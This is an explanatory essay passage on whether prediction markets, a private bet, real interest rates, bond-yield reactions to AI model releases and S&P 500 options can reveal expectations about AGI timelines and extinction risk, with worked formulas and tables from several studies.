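If q is 30% and a dollar is worth half as much with AGI as without it, the price is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6 cents. Readers can also use the table to find q from a price.

| Value of a dollar with AGI, compared with no AGI | Price if the chance is 30% | Chance behind a 20-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 4.1 cents | 71% |
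| Half | 17.6 cents | 33% |
| The same | 30 cents | 20% |
| Double | 46.2 cents | 11% |

Suppose an investor and a programmer agree that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving, but the investor expects it to double their wealth and the programmer expects it to halve their income. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, so the investor would pay at most 17.6 cents for Yes. The programmer would pay up to 46.2 cents, because the contract insures against losing work. The two could trade at any price in between, and whether the market price ends up above or below 30 cents depends on how much money each kind of trader commits.

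Prediction markets are too small to offer much of this insurance. A programmer holding 25,000 contracts, Kalshi's review level, would collect $25,000 once, which might replace a few months' pay. The distortion is also likely to be smaller in the AGI contracts now trading, because they pay out when a company announces AGI, and an announcement alone makes few people richer or poorer.

A private bet agreed in August 2026 comes closer to the formula. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The stakes imply a 20% chance of that happening.

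If MacAskill's side wins, the country will be richer. If the winners were only 15% richer, logarithmic utility would raise the break-even chance from 20% to about 22%. If they were twice as rich, it would be 33%. The bet adjusts the payments for inflation, which preserves their purchasing power but doesn't account for richer people needing the money less. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need money more urgently in a boom. Waiting costs the bettors little because nobody has to set money aside before the bet settles. However, the 20% comes from a negotiation among five people.

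### Why a bond can reflect extinction risk

Financial markets allow enormous stakes and trade heavily, so they show what remains of these problems without caps or thin trading. They also avoid one weakness of an extinction contract. Yes and No contracts pay on the same date, and Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the relative price of two such assets cannot reveal the chance that money becomes worthless, because that chance lowers both prices in the same proportion. A bond buyer gives up a dollar today for a dollar later, so someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years should demand about 2.3 percentage points more interest a year on a ten-year bond.

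Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a forecast of AI timelines on this idea in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They argue that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would either make people much richer or kill them. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates. The standard formula is

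real interest rate = ρ + σ × growth,

where ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the rate from 3% to 31%.

Chow and colleagues next assume that investors would notice if real rates were too low. If rates were 3 points too low, anyone who saw the error could profit by betting against government bonds, and they estimate the potential gain at about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Yet the 30-year US real rate ended 2022 at only 1.6%. They conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or the market is badly wrong.

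Their model shows how high rates should have been under different forecasts:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Raising the chance that the AI turns out hostile from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

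The argument is much stronger against very short timelines than against moderate ones. The model predicts a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is larger than the predicted effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the level of interest rates can't rule out such a chance. The rise of 6.5 or 13 points predicted for very short timelines would be hard to miss, provided the premises hold.

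### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Some evidence supports the link between real interest rates and growth. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in four countries tended to precede faster growth. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But none of those countries grew at anything near 30% during the period.

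Evidence on extinction risk is much weaker, because nobody can observe how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of how people respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People may react differently to a shared and disputed danger. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. The prospect of a disaster that destroys wealth without killing everyone should lower real rates, because people save more to prepare.

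A more serious difficulty is that AI might enrich only a few people, in which case everyone else would still have reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth would have to benefit the whole economy. Maresca disputes this in a 2026 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more.

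An earlier model by Maresca, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), gave the opposite result, because households competed for wealth before AI arrived and pushed interest rates up. The direction of the effect therefore depends on who is expected to own the gains. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it also depends on the kind of growth. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, for instance, they may save to buy them.

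Even without a betting cap, pessimists may be unable to correct bond prices. Someone who bets on rising rates profits only if other investors change their minds before the world ends, which wouldn't happen if a disaster came suddenly. Chow and colleagues reply that such a person should borrow and spend now. In their extreme example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year, and otherwise expects the same income, should be willing to pay up to 100% interest. But banks limit how much people can borrow and charge them more than the government pays. A few thousand pessimists would hardly affect the Treasury market, where private investors held about $17 trillion of debt.

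Share prices are even harder to interpret. Rapid growth could raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and fear of extinction would lower share prices further.

### How bond yields responded to new AI models

To test how investors responded to AI news, Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields, the annual returns on bonds at their market price, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Chow and colleagues' argument implies that yields should have risen if investors took the releases as signs of approaching transformation. Yields instead fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

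The result is only suggestive. Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with random dates in the same years and corrected for testing many bonds at once. The fall was statistically significant over 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.04), but not over 30 (p = 0.13). It was significant over both periods for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for general AI, but there was no significant change around the other 13.

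In a simple model like the one behind the interest-rate argument, yields fall when investors expect less growth or think extreme outcomes are less likely. To explain the fall in yields over all 30 releases, expected growth would have had to drop by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 2.9 percentage points. Either would be a strange response to a series of better AI models, so the simple model probably leaves something out.

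Maresca's account of unequal gains is one alternative explanation. Another is that AI makes wealthy households richer and they save much of the gain. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, though the cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. The investment company PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding long bonds. If PIMCO is right, that half came more from investors' greater willingness to hold long bonds than from any change in expected interest rates.

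Yields may also react differently to open and closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bond investors appear to react to AI news, but the direction of their reaction doesn't show when they expect AGI.

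The real interest rate was low at the end of 2022, but ChatGPT had been out for only a month, so that rate is not evidence of what investors believe in 2026. A higher rate since then would not prove that they expect AGI, because rates can rise for other reasons. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022 alone, and Chow and colleagues thought the likely causes were inflation, the war in Ukraine and central-bank policy.

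### Stock options as an election forecast

Financial markets might at least forecast ordinary events better than prediction markets do. In *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Saiegh estimated Donald Trump's chances from options on the S&P 500 share index and concluded that these estimates beat both polls and prediction markets. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price by a certain date, and its cost reflects how much traders expect the market to move. Saiegh compared options covering the first trading day after the election with options covering a different period, and attributed the extra expected movement to a possible Trump victory.

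On election day, the options covering the result implied annual volatility of 32.19%, while the comparison options implied 24.38%. Saiegh's formula divides the difference between the two figures by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.193, and then uses the normal distribution to convert this into a probability of 57.7%.

| Source | Final chance for Trump | Brier score | Standard deviation of daily forecasts (points) |
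|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 options | 57.7% | 0.179 | 2.3 |
| Polymarket | 62.7% | 0.140 | 5.2 |
| Kalshi | 58.6% | 0.172 | 4.6 |
| PredictIt | 54.0% | 0.212 | 3.3 |

By Brier score, the final prices on Polymarket and Kalshi were both better than the options forecast, though a single election can't establish which method is best. Saiegh judged the options most accurate because their 57.7% forecast is close to Trump's 57.99% share of the electoral votes, but this compares a chance of winning with a share of the votes. A candidate expected to get 55% of the votes can be 95% likely to win.

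The formula also explains much of the options forecast's stability. The formula gives Trump at least a 50% chance whenever the options covering the election imply more volatility than the others, and it can never give him more than about 84%. Even if traders had expected Kamala Harris to win narrowly, uncertainty about the result could have raised the price of those options and kept Trump's estimated chance above 50%.

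Saiegh doesn't attribute the result to deeper trading, noting that small investors account for 35% to 60% of trading in S&P 500 options and that Polymarket had also grown large. The study is therefore poor evidence that deep markets forecast events better. Options are more useful for estimating how strongly an event would affect the economy. Saiegh calculated that traders expected a Trump victory to raise the index by 2.68%, and it rose 2.5% the next day. A similar estimate for AGI would be valuable, since the value of a dollar after AGI depends on how much the economy changes. But the method compares options that cover a known date with options that don't, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive.
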